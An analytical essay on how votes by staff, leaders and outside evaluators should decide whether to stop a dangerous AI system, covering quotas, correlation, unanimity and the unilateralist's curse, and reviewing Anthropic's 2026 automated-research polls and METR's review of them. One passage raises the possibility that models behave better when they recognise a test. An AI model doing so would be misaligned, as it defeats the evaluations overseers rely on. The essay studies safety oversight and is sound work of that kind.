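Suppose voters are right 90% of the time when a system is safe and 40% of the time when it is dangerous. If the two cases are equally common, their average competence is 65%. When the system is safe, a majority of 101 voters is almost always right. When it is dangerous, about 40 of the 101 recognise the danger on average, but a majority needs 51. Condorcet's formula, with p = 0.4 and n = 101, gives the group about a 2% chance of detecting the danger, compared with 40% for one voter chosen at random. The group's overall accuracy is about 51%, lower than the 65% average for individual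 voters.

A good track record can hide this failure. Suppose one system in ten is dangerous, and a single voter judges 90% of safe systems and 40% of dangerous ones correctly. That voter is right 85% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4), while the majority is right about 90% of the time. But the majority does hardly better than always answering "safe", which would be right exactly 90% of the time.

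Correlation between voters would make this vote less bad. If the correlation were 0.1 when the system was dangerous, the majority would detect the danger roughly 27% of the time, by the same approximation as before. Correlation makes a group behave more like a single member, which helps when a single member does better than the majority.

The votes still contain useful information. About 40 people vote "dangerous" when the system is dangerous, and about ten do when it is safe. Under majority rule, both results count as "safe", but a lower quota for stopping could distinguish them.

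### What this means for one company's staff

Anthropic's staff are a useful test case because the company already asks for their comments. The theory shows how each influence on them would affect a vote, but the strength of most of these influences is conjecture.

Shared data is the best-supported reason to expect staff votes to be correlated. Anthropic's staff comment on a single Risk Report, and many of them have little other evidence about systems they don't work on. Shared data also biases the vote if the company's tests miss real dangers more often than they raise false alarms, which could happen if models behave better when they recognise a test.

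Hiring people who believe in the company's mission probably also makes their votes more correlated, because they are likely to share assumptions about how AI will develop. We can only guess which way this biases them. People who join a company to build powerful AI safely may be too ready to believe it can be done. But they may also worry about AI more than other engineers do, and so be quicker to see danger.

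Employees who own shares in the company have a financial reason to hope that a system is safe, since a pause could lower the shares' value. A disaster could lower it too, so the incentive isn't entirely one-sided. One vote in a thousand rarely decides the outcome, so shares are more likely to bias votes through wishful thinking than through calculated self-interest. A constant bias doesn't make the votes more correlated, but one that grows and fades, for instance around a share sale, does.

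Even a moderate bias could make a vote much less likely to detect danger. Suppose that each unbiased employee has a 60% chance of correctly voting "dangerous", and that bias moves 15 in every 100 employees from "dangerous" to "safe". Each employee's chance of voting correctly on a dangerous system then falls to 45%, and the chance that a majority of 101 employees detects the danger falls from 98% to 16%. Whether owning shares biases employees by anywhere near this much is conjecture.

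Loyalty to a leader mainly makes employees' votes more correlated. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) builds on a standard model in which an opinion leader influences how others vote. Suppose that everyone, including the leader, has a 60% chance of being right when judging independently, and that each employee has a 30% chance of copying the leader instead. When the leader is wrong, only 70% × 60% = 42% of employees vote correctly on average, so the majority vote of a large staff is wrong too. The staff is then no more reliable than the leader. If the chance of copying is below one sixth, a large enough staff can outvote a mistaken leader. Loyalty adds bias only if the leader leans one way. Whether employees defer this much, especially in a secret ballot, is conjecture.

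Departures can add bias even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 600 of 1,000 employees would recognise a particular danger, but half of those 600 resign over earlier safety decisions before the vote. Only 300 of the remaining 700, or 43%, would recognise it, so a majority would miss it. The bias would go the other way if impatient employees left for faster-moving rivals. Knowing the actual effect would require measuring which group leaves more often and whether its members judge danger better.

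A single staff poll could not measure any of these biases, because a well-informed staff would also produce a lopsided result in a clear case. Measuring them would take a series of past questions with known answers, including some about systems that turned out to be dangerous.

Most of these problems also affect company leaders, so they would remain if two executives made the decision instead of the staff. Leaders read the same Risk Report and often own more shares than their employees do.

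Bringing in people from other organisations does more to reduce correlation. Bertalanič and Fortuna extend the calculation of the effective number of votes to groups whose members are more closely linked to each other than to outsiders. Suppose the correlation is 0.1 within each organisation and 0.02 between organisations. A thousand voters from one company then count as 9.9 independent votes, 500 from each of two organisations count as 16.4, and 100 from each of ten count as 34.6. The gain depends on the outsiders having their own evidence. If all ten organisations rely on the company's report, the correlation between them will be much higher than 0.02.

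## How many votes should it take to stop?

A majority is the usual cut-off for a vote, and Anthropic used one in a staff poll on automated AI research. But it is often the wrong one when one error does far more harm than the other, or when voters recognise one answer more easily than the other. Both conditions hold in the earlier example of 101 voters, who each vote "dangerous" 40% of the time when a system is dangerous and 10% of the time when it is safe. A majority rule would detect a dangerous system only about 2% of the time, but a quota of 23 "dangerous" votes would detect it more than 99.9% of the time.

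### Deriving the best quota

For n independent voters of equal ability, the best quota depends on four other numbers:

- d, the probability of danger before anyone votes (here 0.1)
- a, the chance that a voter raises an alarm when the system is dangerous (0.4)
- b, the chance that a voter raises an alarm when the system is safe (0.1)
- C, how many times worse a missed danger is than a false alarm (10)

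The voters' two error rates are 1 − a, for missing a danger, and b, for raising a false alarm.

An alarm is a/b = 4 times as likely if the system is dangerous as if it is safe, so each alarm multiplies the odds of danger by 4. Each vote of "safe" multiplies them by (1 − a)/(1 − b) = 2/3. After k alarms, the odds of danger are

d/(1 − d) × (a/b)ᵏ × ((1 − a)/(1 − b))ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

If a false alarm again counts as 1 unit of harm, stopping has the lower expected harm when C times the probability of danger exceeds the probability of safety, or in other words when the odds of danger multiplied by C are above 1. With C = 10, that means a probability of danger above 1 in 11, or 9.1%. Taking logarithms and solving for k gives the rule: stop if

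k > [n log((1 − b)/(1 − a)) − log(C × d/(1 − d))] / log(a(1 − b)/(b(1 − a))).

In the example, the threshold is (40.95 − 0.11)/1.79 = 22.8, so the company should stop at 23 alarms. The probability of danger is 2.3% with 22 alarms and 12.6% with 23.

This quota fails to stop about one dangerous system in 12,000 and stops about one safe system in 7,500. The expected harm is 0.0002 units per decision, compared with 0.98 under majority rule. Majority rule is worse here than stopping every system without a vote, which has an expected harm of 0.9 units.

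Economists developed this result in stages. *Are qualified majority rules special?* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1984) derives the best special majority from the voters' ability, their number and an initial bias towards the status quo. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) lets the two error rates differ. *The Optimal Decision Rule for Fixed-Size Committees in Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, 1997) gives the general rule, which also covers voters of unequal ability. As in the simpler rule described earlier, each vote has a weight. *First and Second Best Voting Rules in Committees* (Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich, 2007) gives this weight as the logarithm of a(1 − b)/(b(1 − a)). A specialist who recognises 90% of dangerous systems and 90% of safe ones would have about 2.5 times the weight of a voter in the example.

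### What moves the quota

The cost of a missed danger changes the best quota much more, as a share of the votes, in a small group than in a large one. This table keeps the 10% prior probability of danger and changes only the cost ratio:

| Missed danger is worse by a factor of | Five voters, right 80% of the time in both cases | 101 voters, right 80% of the time in both cases | The 101 voters in the example |
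|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 52 | 25 |
| 10 | 3 | 51 | 23 |
| 100 | 2 | 50 | 22 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 49 | 21 |

A panel of five should stop if even one member votes to stop, when a missed danger is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. With 101 voters, the votes provide so much evidence that this ratio hardly changes the number needed to stop. Sah and Stiglitz proved that majority rule is best when the two error rates are equal and the harms and prior probabilities balance out, as they nearly do in the second row. They also showed that, with equal error rates, the best rule gets closer to a majority as the group grows.

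The voters in the example need a low quota mainly because their error rates are unequal. Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues (2019) explain in *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems* that a large group can tell the two cases apart only if its quota, as a share of the votes, lies between b and a. In the example that range is 10% to 40%, so a majority quota is too high.

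The wording of the question can instead raise the best quota. Employees who are asked "Should we stop?" rather than "Is it dangerous?" may already allow for how bad a disaster would be and vote to stop on slight evidence. If 90% of them vote to stop when the system is dangerous and 60% when it is safe, the best quota is 79 of 101 votes. A low quota would then count the harm of a disaster twice, and even a simple majority would stop almost every safe system.

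A company doesn't need to know its voters' error rates exactly, provided the voters are independent. In the original example, any quota from 20 to 28 keeps both of the group's error rates below 0.4%. But a large mistake about the voters' error rates still does serious damage. If voters raise false alarms 25% of the time instead of the assumed 10%, a quota of 23 stops nearly three quarters of safe systems.

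### Correlation makes the quota less reliable

The tiny error rates above assume that voters make mistakes independently. A standard way to model correlation is to let the voters' chance of raising an alarm vary from case to case around its average, following a beta distribution. With a correlation of 0.1, the quota of 23 misses about 14% of dangerous systems and stops about 12% of safe ones. The expected harm rises from 0.0002 to about 0.25, which is still much better than majority rule.

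Correlation also makes the relative harm of the two errors matter again, because the votes carry less evidence. In this model, the best quota is 39 if the errors are equally bad, 20 if a missed danger is ten times as bad, and 9 if it is 100 times as bad. For independent voters, those quotas were 25, 23 and 22. People who disagree about how bad a disaster would be will therefore favor different quotas.

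*Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* (Wolf, Krause and colleagues, 2015) combined radiologists' real judgments in three ways. In all three, larger groups detected more true cases, raised fewer false alarms and outperformed their best member. The gains levelled off at about nine people. However, a hospital can adjust the number of votes it requires because radiologists judge many similar cases whose true answers later become known, while an AI company judging a new kind of system has no comparable record to work from.

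### When everyone must approve, and when anyone may

Companies often use a chain of approvals instead of a vote. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compared hierarchies with polyarchies. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it. In a polyarchy, any one of several decision-makers can approve a project, even if another has rejected it. A polyarchy accepts more good projects and more bad ones than a hierarchy.

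Take three independent reviewers, each of whom approves 90% of safe systems and 20% of dangerous ones. With a 10% prior probability of danger, the results are:

| Rule for going ahead | Safe systems stopped | Dangerous systems approved | Expected harm if C = 10 | Expected harm if C = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three must approve | 27.1% | 0.8% | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Two of three must approve | 2.8% | 10.4% | 0.13 | 1.07 |
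| Any one may approve | 0.1% | 48.8% | 0.49 | 4.88 |

A hierarchy is the best of the three if a missed danger is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, but requiring two approvals out of three is better if a missed danger is ten times as bad. A hierarchy also saves work, because later reviewers see only what earlier ones have approved.

Anthropic's rule that the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide jointly resembles a two-level hierarchy if both must agree. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does not count as a level, because the chief executive can go ahead without its support. The calculation also assumes that people at each level judge independently, so an executive who approves whatever the reviewers have approved adds no protection.

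Sah and Stiglitz were writing about whole economies as well as firms, and they compared a polyarchy to a market in which one firm may take up an idea that another has turned down. The AI industry works this way when each company can release a dangerous system without the others' consent. The industry could be a polyarchy even if every company in it had a strict internal hierarchy.

### The unilateralist's curse

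Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe what happens when any one of several well-meaning actors can take a step that affects everyone. If each of N actors independently has a probability p of wrongly judging a harmful step to be good, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If five companies independently assess a dangerous step, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one takes the step is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. With ten companies, the chance is about 65%.

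The curse arises even though nobody in this model is selfish or biased, because the most optimistic judgment decides the outcome, whereas a majority vote follows the middle one. It resembles the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

Correlation between the companies' errors reduces this problem. Suppose half of each company's 10% error comes from misleading evidence shared by all five. The chance that at least one company goes ahead falls from 41% to about 28%, because the mistakes tend to happen together. If all the errors were shared, the chance would be 10%.

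Companies could also reduce it by reasoning about each other's judgments. Suppose a step is as likely to be safe as dangerous, and each company independently judges it correctly 90% of the time. If one company judges it safe and four judge it dangerous, the odds that it is safe are 9 × (1/9)⁴, or 1 to 729, so the company that judged it safe should hold back. Bostrom and colleagues show that actors can make a similar correction without communicating if each acts only when a step looks better than some threshold above zero, which rises with the number of actors. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, therefore treats the curse as a problem for people who ignore their own fallibility, not for everyone who can act alone. But an AI company may not know whether its rivals are waiting because they think the step is dangerous or because they can't take it yet.

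Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone. One way to follow it is a majority vote among those who could take the step. With the five companies above, a majority would wrongly approve the dangerous step 0.9% of the time, compared with 41% when any one company can act alone. The vote works only if the losers accept the result, because a single company that refuses can still take the step.

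Bostrom and colleagues also see a difficulty in choosing the voters. Some actors may be unable to take the step because they judged it harmful and stopped developing the ability, and leaving them out would tilt the vote towards optimists. A vote among frontier AI companies would have this flaw, since it would exclude people who declined to build frontier AI because they thought it too dangerous.

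*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that lone dissenters have often done good, and Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly favour their principle. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, although most people with the same access would presumably have voted against it. They reply that successes may be more memorable than failures, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse was a useful counterweight. The objection is weaker for steps that could cause a catastrophe, which later dissenters could not undo.

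The same arithmetic applies to vetoes. If five parties must all consent and each wrongly rejects a safe step 10% of the time, they will block 41% of safe steps. Giving each of the 101 voters a veto would stop almost every safe system, because one false alarm would be enough.

### Why requiring unanimity can backfire

So far, every voter has reported an honest opinion. But people who care only about reaching the right decision may have a reason to vote against their own judgment, because a vote matters only when the others are split so that one more decides the result, and that split is evidence about which decision is right.

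Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) applied this reasoning to juries in *Convicting the Innocent*. In their model, strategic voting can make wrongful convictions more likely when all jurors must agree to convict than under many other rules, even though requiring unanimity seems to protect innocent defendants. Under unanimity, it can also make wrongful convictions more likely in larger juries than in smaller ones.

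The same thing can happen on a safety panel. Suppose 11 reviewers must all approve a system before release. Each independently forms the right impression 80% of the time, the prior probability of danger is 10%, and a missed danger is ten times as bad as a false alarm. If everyone votes honestly, the panel almost never approves a dangerous system, but it also blocks 91% of safe ones.

The vote of a reviewer who thinks the system is dangerous matters only if the other ten approve. If those ten vote honestly, their approvals far outweigh her doubts, so she should approve too. But if every doubter approved, approvals would carry no information, and she should follow her doubts. In equilibrium, doubters approve about 78% of the time, which makes the other ten approvals just weak enough as evidence of safety that a doubter is indifferent between approving and objecting.

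The panel then approves about 12% of dangerous systems and blocks 39% of safe ones. Under majority rule, honest voting is an equilibrium, and both error rates are 1.2%. Unanimity looks more cautious, but it lets through about ten times as many dangerous systems. Adding reviewers doesn't help either, since under unanimity a panel of three would approve only 6.6% of dangerous systems, compared with about 12% for the panel of 11.

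This result depends on reviewers voting without sharing what they know. Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* adds communication among jurors and the possibility of a mistrial, and finds conditions under which jurors vote honestly and unanimity works well. A doubter who can discuss the evidence with the others has less reason to guess what they have seen. But Feddersen told Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, that unanimity does not seem to promote discussion as well as some people had thought.

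It is unclear whether safety reviewers reason this way in practice, but it is easy to imagine a reviewer doing so less deliberately, approving despite doubts because ten capable colleagues found nothing wrong. A company can reduce this risk by collecting written judgments before any reviewer learns the voting rule or how others voted.

An organization can also choose the quota without knowing whether its staff will vote honestly or strategically. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich prove that if voters share the same goals, the best quota is the same whether they are honest, strategic or a mixture of the two. Strategic voting can help, since weaker judges may cancel out each other's votes and leave the decision to better ones. The proof does not cover voters who can adjust how sure they must be before raising an alarm, or employees who disagree about how much risk is worth taking.

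### When the reasons win and the conclusion loses

A group's votes can also contradict each other, even if every member is consistent. Suppose a company has agreed to stop if a model can carry out serious cyberattacks and its safeguards would fail. Three reviewers judge both points:

| | Can the model carry out serious attacks? | Would the safeguards fail? | Should the company stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
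| Reviewer 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Two of the three accept each premise, so a vote on the premises leads to a stop, but two of the three reject the conclusion, so a vote on the conclusion lets the company go ahead. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Whoever chooses the ballot questions can decide the outcome without changing anyone's mind.

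Voting on the premises detects danger better in this kind of case. Suppose both premises are true and each reviewer judges each premise correctly with probability 0.7, with independent errors. A majority of three reviewers gets one premise right with probability 0.784, and both with probability 0.784² = 0.61. If the reviewers vote on the conclusion instead, each votes to stop only if they accept both premises, which has probability 0.7² = 0.49, so a majority votes to stop with probability 0.485. With 101 reviewers, voting on the premises almost certainly stops the dangerous system, while a majority vote on the conclusion stops it only 42% of the time.

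In a small group, voting on the premises causes more false alarms. If only one premise is true, three reviewers wrongly stop 17% of the time when they vote on the premises and 11% when they vote on the conclusion. A large group can solve most of the problem by lowering the quota, without a separate vote on each premise. About 49% of the 101 voters favour stopping when both premises are true, and about 21% do when only one is, so a quota of about a third would separate the two cases.

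## How did staff, company leaders and outside evaluators judge whether AI is automating AI research?

Quotas and weights help only if the people voting can judge the facts, and AI companies rarely publish enough for anyone to check whether voters can. Anthropic is a partial exception on the subject of automated AI research. During 2026, three parties judged closely related questions about it: small groups of Anthropic's staff, the company's leaders, and METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier AI models. They worked at different times and with different evidence, so comparing their answers is not a fair test of who judges best.

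### A threshold that changed

In early 2026, a model crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research if it could do the entire job of an entry-level researcher who works remotely, according to the company's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic stressed that this requires competence over long projects, not just on most of a junior researcher's short tasks. A higher threshold covered models that could dramatically speed up AI progress, but Anthropic had not yet worked out detailed commitments for it.

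The July 2026 version of the policy asks about speed instead. As Cotra summarises it, Anthropic meets the threshold when two things are true:

- It observes or expects AI capabilities to be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
- The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating the research, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

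This change affects who is well placed to judge. An engineer can compare a model with junior colleagues, but judging the company's overall rate of progress requires internal records that few employees study. The word "expects" also means that a forecast can be enough for Anthropic to cross the threshold.

### The Opus 4.6 poll

Opus 4.6 had passed most of the automated tests that Anthropic relied on to show that a model was below the threshold, so the tests no longer gave a clear result. Anthropic therefore polled its staff and based its decision mainly on the poll.

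Anthropic asked sixteen members of its technical staff whether the model was more likely than not to become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and keep track of long tasks). Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two thought the model could already do the job.

Anthropic then contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely". Several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with their answer on the threshold, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic said the five had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

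That overstated the result. One of the five never directly answered the question, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the company's February 2026 report on the same model. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR counted 15 employees who put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one who gave no direct answer.

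METR also found a significant problem in the answer options. The lowest one was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 employees had seen a 40% chance that the model would soon cross the threshold, they would all have chosen that option, and the poll would have shown 16 votes to none. METR suggested adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

METR also thought the framing might have encouraged reassuring answers. Staff read at the start of the survey that it was a main input in deciding whether the model needed the next level of safeguards. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". All 16 employees read the same words, so adding respondents would not remove any bias the wording caused.

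Following up only with employees who said yes could have made the count too low, even if nobody felt pressured. Suppose that 30 of 100 employees think a model could replace a junior researcher, and that one in ten on each side misreads the question and gives the opposite answer. The first count is 27 + 7 = 34 in favour. If the company checks only those 34, it corrects the seven mistaken answers and ends up with 27. Checking everyone would also find the three people who mistakenly said no, giving the true figure of 30. METR called the selective follow-up a minor issue and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

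METR considered the small sample another minor issue, but it matters a great deal for any quota. Anthropic had set no cut-off for the Opus 4.6 poll, though it had set one for the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5. That model would pass if a majority thought it could not automate a junior researcher's job and a majority thought it made them less than three times as productive. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that a majority was the wrong standard. He argued that if even a quarter of employees thought a model could do the job, that would be strong evidence of a substantial chance that it could. In such a case, the best quota may be well below half.

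The first answers about Opus 4.6 would have passed a majority test but failed Greenblatt's, since five of 16 is 31%. But a standard 95% confidence interval for that share runs from 14% to 56%, so 16 answers could not show whether the share among all technical staff was below a quarter or above a half, even if Anthropic had chosen the 16 people at random.

Earlier polls had concentrated on heavy users of the models, but this one deliberately included people from general research channels and infrastructure roles. Anthropic explained that heavy users may do work that is unusually easy to automate, while light users may not know what the model can do. It said it would like to poll a wider range of staff. The company has reached more people on a less consequential subject, surveying 132 engineers and researchers about how they used its models in their daily work.

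METR still agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but mostly because of evidence from outside the poll. It had run its own tests of the model, and months of public use had produced no credible reports of Opus 4.6 substantially automating any dangerous field of science. METR wrote that without this evidence, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. Greenblatt had similarly agreed with Anthropic's judgement of Opus 4.5 but found the published evidence for it weak.

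The staff were probably right about Opus 4.6, but the poll gave outsiders little reason to believe them. Anthropic did not rely entirely on the poll. It described the model as in a "gray zone" and prepared the report on sabotage risks that its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold. This reduced the potential harm if the staff had missed a danger, because the company had taken one of the main precautions anyway.

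METR also objected that progress might become dangerously fast even if AI could not entirely replace a researcher. For example, AI systems might do all the engineering, run every experiment and analyse the results while people chose the direction of the research. Improving the poll would not have met this objection, because staff could correctly answer "no" to the question about jobs and still miss this danger. The July wording covers this case because it asks about speed.

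Anthropic polled staff again about Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model than Opus 4.6. According to *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, one of 18 employees thought it could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer. Two of 16 had at first said something similar about Opus 4.6. The groups are too small for this difference to be evidence that staff were less impressed by Mythos Preview, since one more such answer about it would have made the two shares almost equal, at 11% and 12.5%.

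### Feeling faster and being faster

The same polls asked employees how much more productive the models made them. For Opus 4.6, the estimated gains ranged from 30% to 700%. The median was 100%, or twice as productive, and a few very high answers pulled the mean up to 152%.

METR doubts that people can judge how much AI speeds up their own work, largely because of a trial it ran in 2025. Sixteen experienced software developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each task. The developers predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer when they could use AI.

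The AI tools in that trial are long out of date, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) gave newer data. Developers who returned from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, though both estimates were consistent with no effect. METR thought the true gains were probably larger. Some developers refused to take part if they had to work without AI, and others held back tasks they didn't want to do without it, so the trial missed many of the cases in which AI helped most. Such trials become harder to run as the tools improve, because fewer people will agree to work without them.

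METR's 2026 survey of 349 technical workers had more than 20 times as many respondents as the Opus 4.6 poll, which reduces the effect of chance. But a larger sample does not correct an error that most respondents share, such as the mistaken belief among participants in the 2025 trial that AI was saving them time.

Anthropic staff reported even larger gains as the models improved. With Mythos Preview, they reported a fourfold increase in productivity. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, questioned that figure in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. It asked Anthropic to define what it was measuring and suggested that a third party survey the staff instead. By October 2026, employees were saying in informal Slack polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that they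 voted with emoji reactions and that METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

Even an accurate answer about personal speed would not show how fast the company's research was moving. Suppose a researcher spends half the week writing code and half on other work, such as waiting for experiments and deciding what to try next. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the same work takes 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55 weeks, so the researcher is about 1.8 times as fast overall. Even if coding took no time at all, the researcher would be only twice as fast. METR's Thomas Kwa uses a similar limit to explain why a large increase in Anthropic's code output need not speed up its research by as much.

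Cotra argues that, given the same bottlenecks, the 12-fold figure may be about right. Progress in AI comes from growth in computing power and better methods. If both normally contribute equally, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra allows a range of two to three times.

Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In the simple model Cotra uses, the two matter equally, so without more computing power, tripling the rate of discovery takes 3² = 9 times as much labour, and doubling it takes four times as much. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the labour needed to perhaps ten times as much.

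On this view, staff could work ten times faster while the company's models improve only twice as fast. The match with the Slack polls is suggestive, but Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain, and its range, from four to more than nine, would fit many poll results. The self-reports in 2026 may have been much too high or roughly correct. Either way, a staff poll about personal productivity could not show whether Anthropic had crossed a threshold for the pace of progress.

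### What the company said in August

Besides staff impressions, Anthropic's leaders could see the results of unreleased models and the company's records of computing power, hiring and AI use. But it was hard to separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes.

Anthropic had already faced this problem with Mythos Preview. A summary titled *Claude Mythos Preview* reports that the company's index of model capabilities was rising between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on the calculation. Anthropic attributed the acceleration to human research and concluded that the threshold did not apply, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. That conclusion depended on a judgement about causes, which is much harder for outsiders to check than a benchmark score.

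Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered models up to 15 July. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, was less definite. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below 2, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. But the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

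METR used the private figures to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 on one of the company's leading indicators, and thought "roughly two" would have been a more informative description than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

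The public statement matched Anthropic's best estimate, and the company had a reason to think the true figure was lower. But the statement left out that the estimate was 1.97, just below the threshold of 2, with a real possibility that the true figure was above it. Readers who know this will prepare differently from those told only "not yet". The staff poll had lost the same kind of information by putting every chance below 50% into one category.

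Any claim that self-interest influenced the wording is conjecture. A company has an incentive to report that it is below a threshold that brings new duties and attention, and the people who wrote the sentence knew more than those who read it. But Anthropic also chose to show METR the private version, and nobody outside the company would otherwise have known that it differed from the public one.

### METR's assessment

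METR then made its own estimate. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports. The data included test scores for unreleased models, training records, and the company's own analyses and forecasts. METR did not ask for access to the unreleased models and did not have it. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

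METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have clear, gradable answers, so it may not carry over to open-ended work.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
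|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Anthropic's capability index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, with other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Changing METR's other assumptions, such as how task difficulty is distributed, could lower the estimate to 1.1, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

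Identifying the cause of the acceleration was even harder. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase by October 2026, though other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. In interviews, one researcher described trying many more ideas now that each no longer took a day or two to set up, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the acceleration came from AI.

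Whether these figures put Anthropic over the threshold depends on how one reads the policy. Cotra concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it, since overall progress had doubled and AI was the likely main cause. Another reading is that AI alone must double the pace. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be 1.2 times the earlier rate, so AI multiplies it by about 1.67, which falls short of the threshold on this reading. The policy also compares current progress with the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. If Anthropic's progress was unusually slow before late 2025, METR's comparison overstates the acceleration by that standard.

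Two competent people could therefore accept every number in METR's assessment and still disagree about the threshold. A vote would not help much. When the best estimate is almost exactly at the threshold, each judge has about a 50% chance of correctly answering "is it above 2?", so adding judges makes the majority little more reliable. Asking each judge for a number and publishing the spread would preserve more of what they know.

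Access to information about unreleased models seems to have mattered at least as much as expertise. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year, and that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. Someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise steady progress, but the scores of unreleased models made a lasting change more plausible. Mowshowitz was less surprised by the result and thought that outsiders should have given more weight to what the companies had been saying.

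Readers of METR's assessment, like METR before it had access, cannot see most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic redacted it to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could say that there were redactions and where they mattered, but not what they covered. It acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made those conclusions harder to check, but defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help rivals speed up.

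The agreement between McCandlish and METR would be stronger evidence if they had worked separately. METR chose its own methods and reached its own conclusions, but its data came from Anthropic and the people it interviewed were Anthropic employees. If the company's capability index is misleading, the staff, the leaders and METR could all make the same mistake.

METR contributed most clearly as a critic. It found the missing answer in the staff poll, the reassuring questions, and the differences between the public and private versions of the August report. It could document each of these without knowing the true rate of progress. Its own estimate of that rate was much less certain than these findings.

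### Anthropic declares the threshold met

Anthropic changed its position in November. It planned to go public later that month, according to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. In a securities filing at the start of the month, the company warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR's assessment came out, it said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

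The policy allows this because the threshold covers progress that the company "observes or expects". The November statement therefore does not contradict the one in August, since Anthropic could still believe that AI had not yet doubled its pace but expect it to do so soon. The November statement also does not confirm METR's estimate, which was about progress that had already happened.

The earlier filing shows that Anthropic was already close to making the statement, so the short gap between the two publications is weak evidence that METR caused the change. Selling shares also changed Anthropic's incentives. A company may face lawsuits from investors if it leaves a serious risk out of a securities filing, and news of rapid progress may attract investors. Both incentives would make it easier to declare the threshold met in November than in August.

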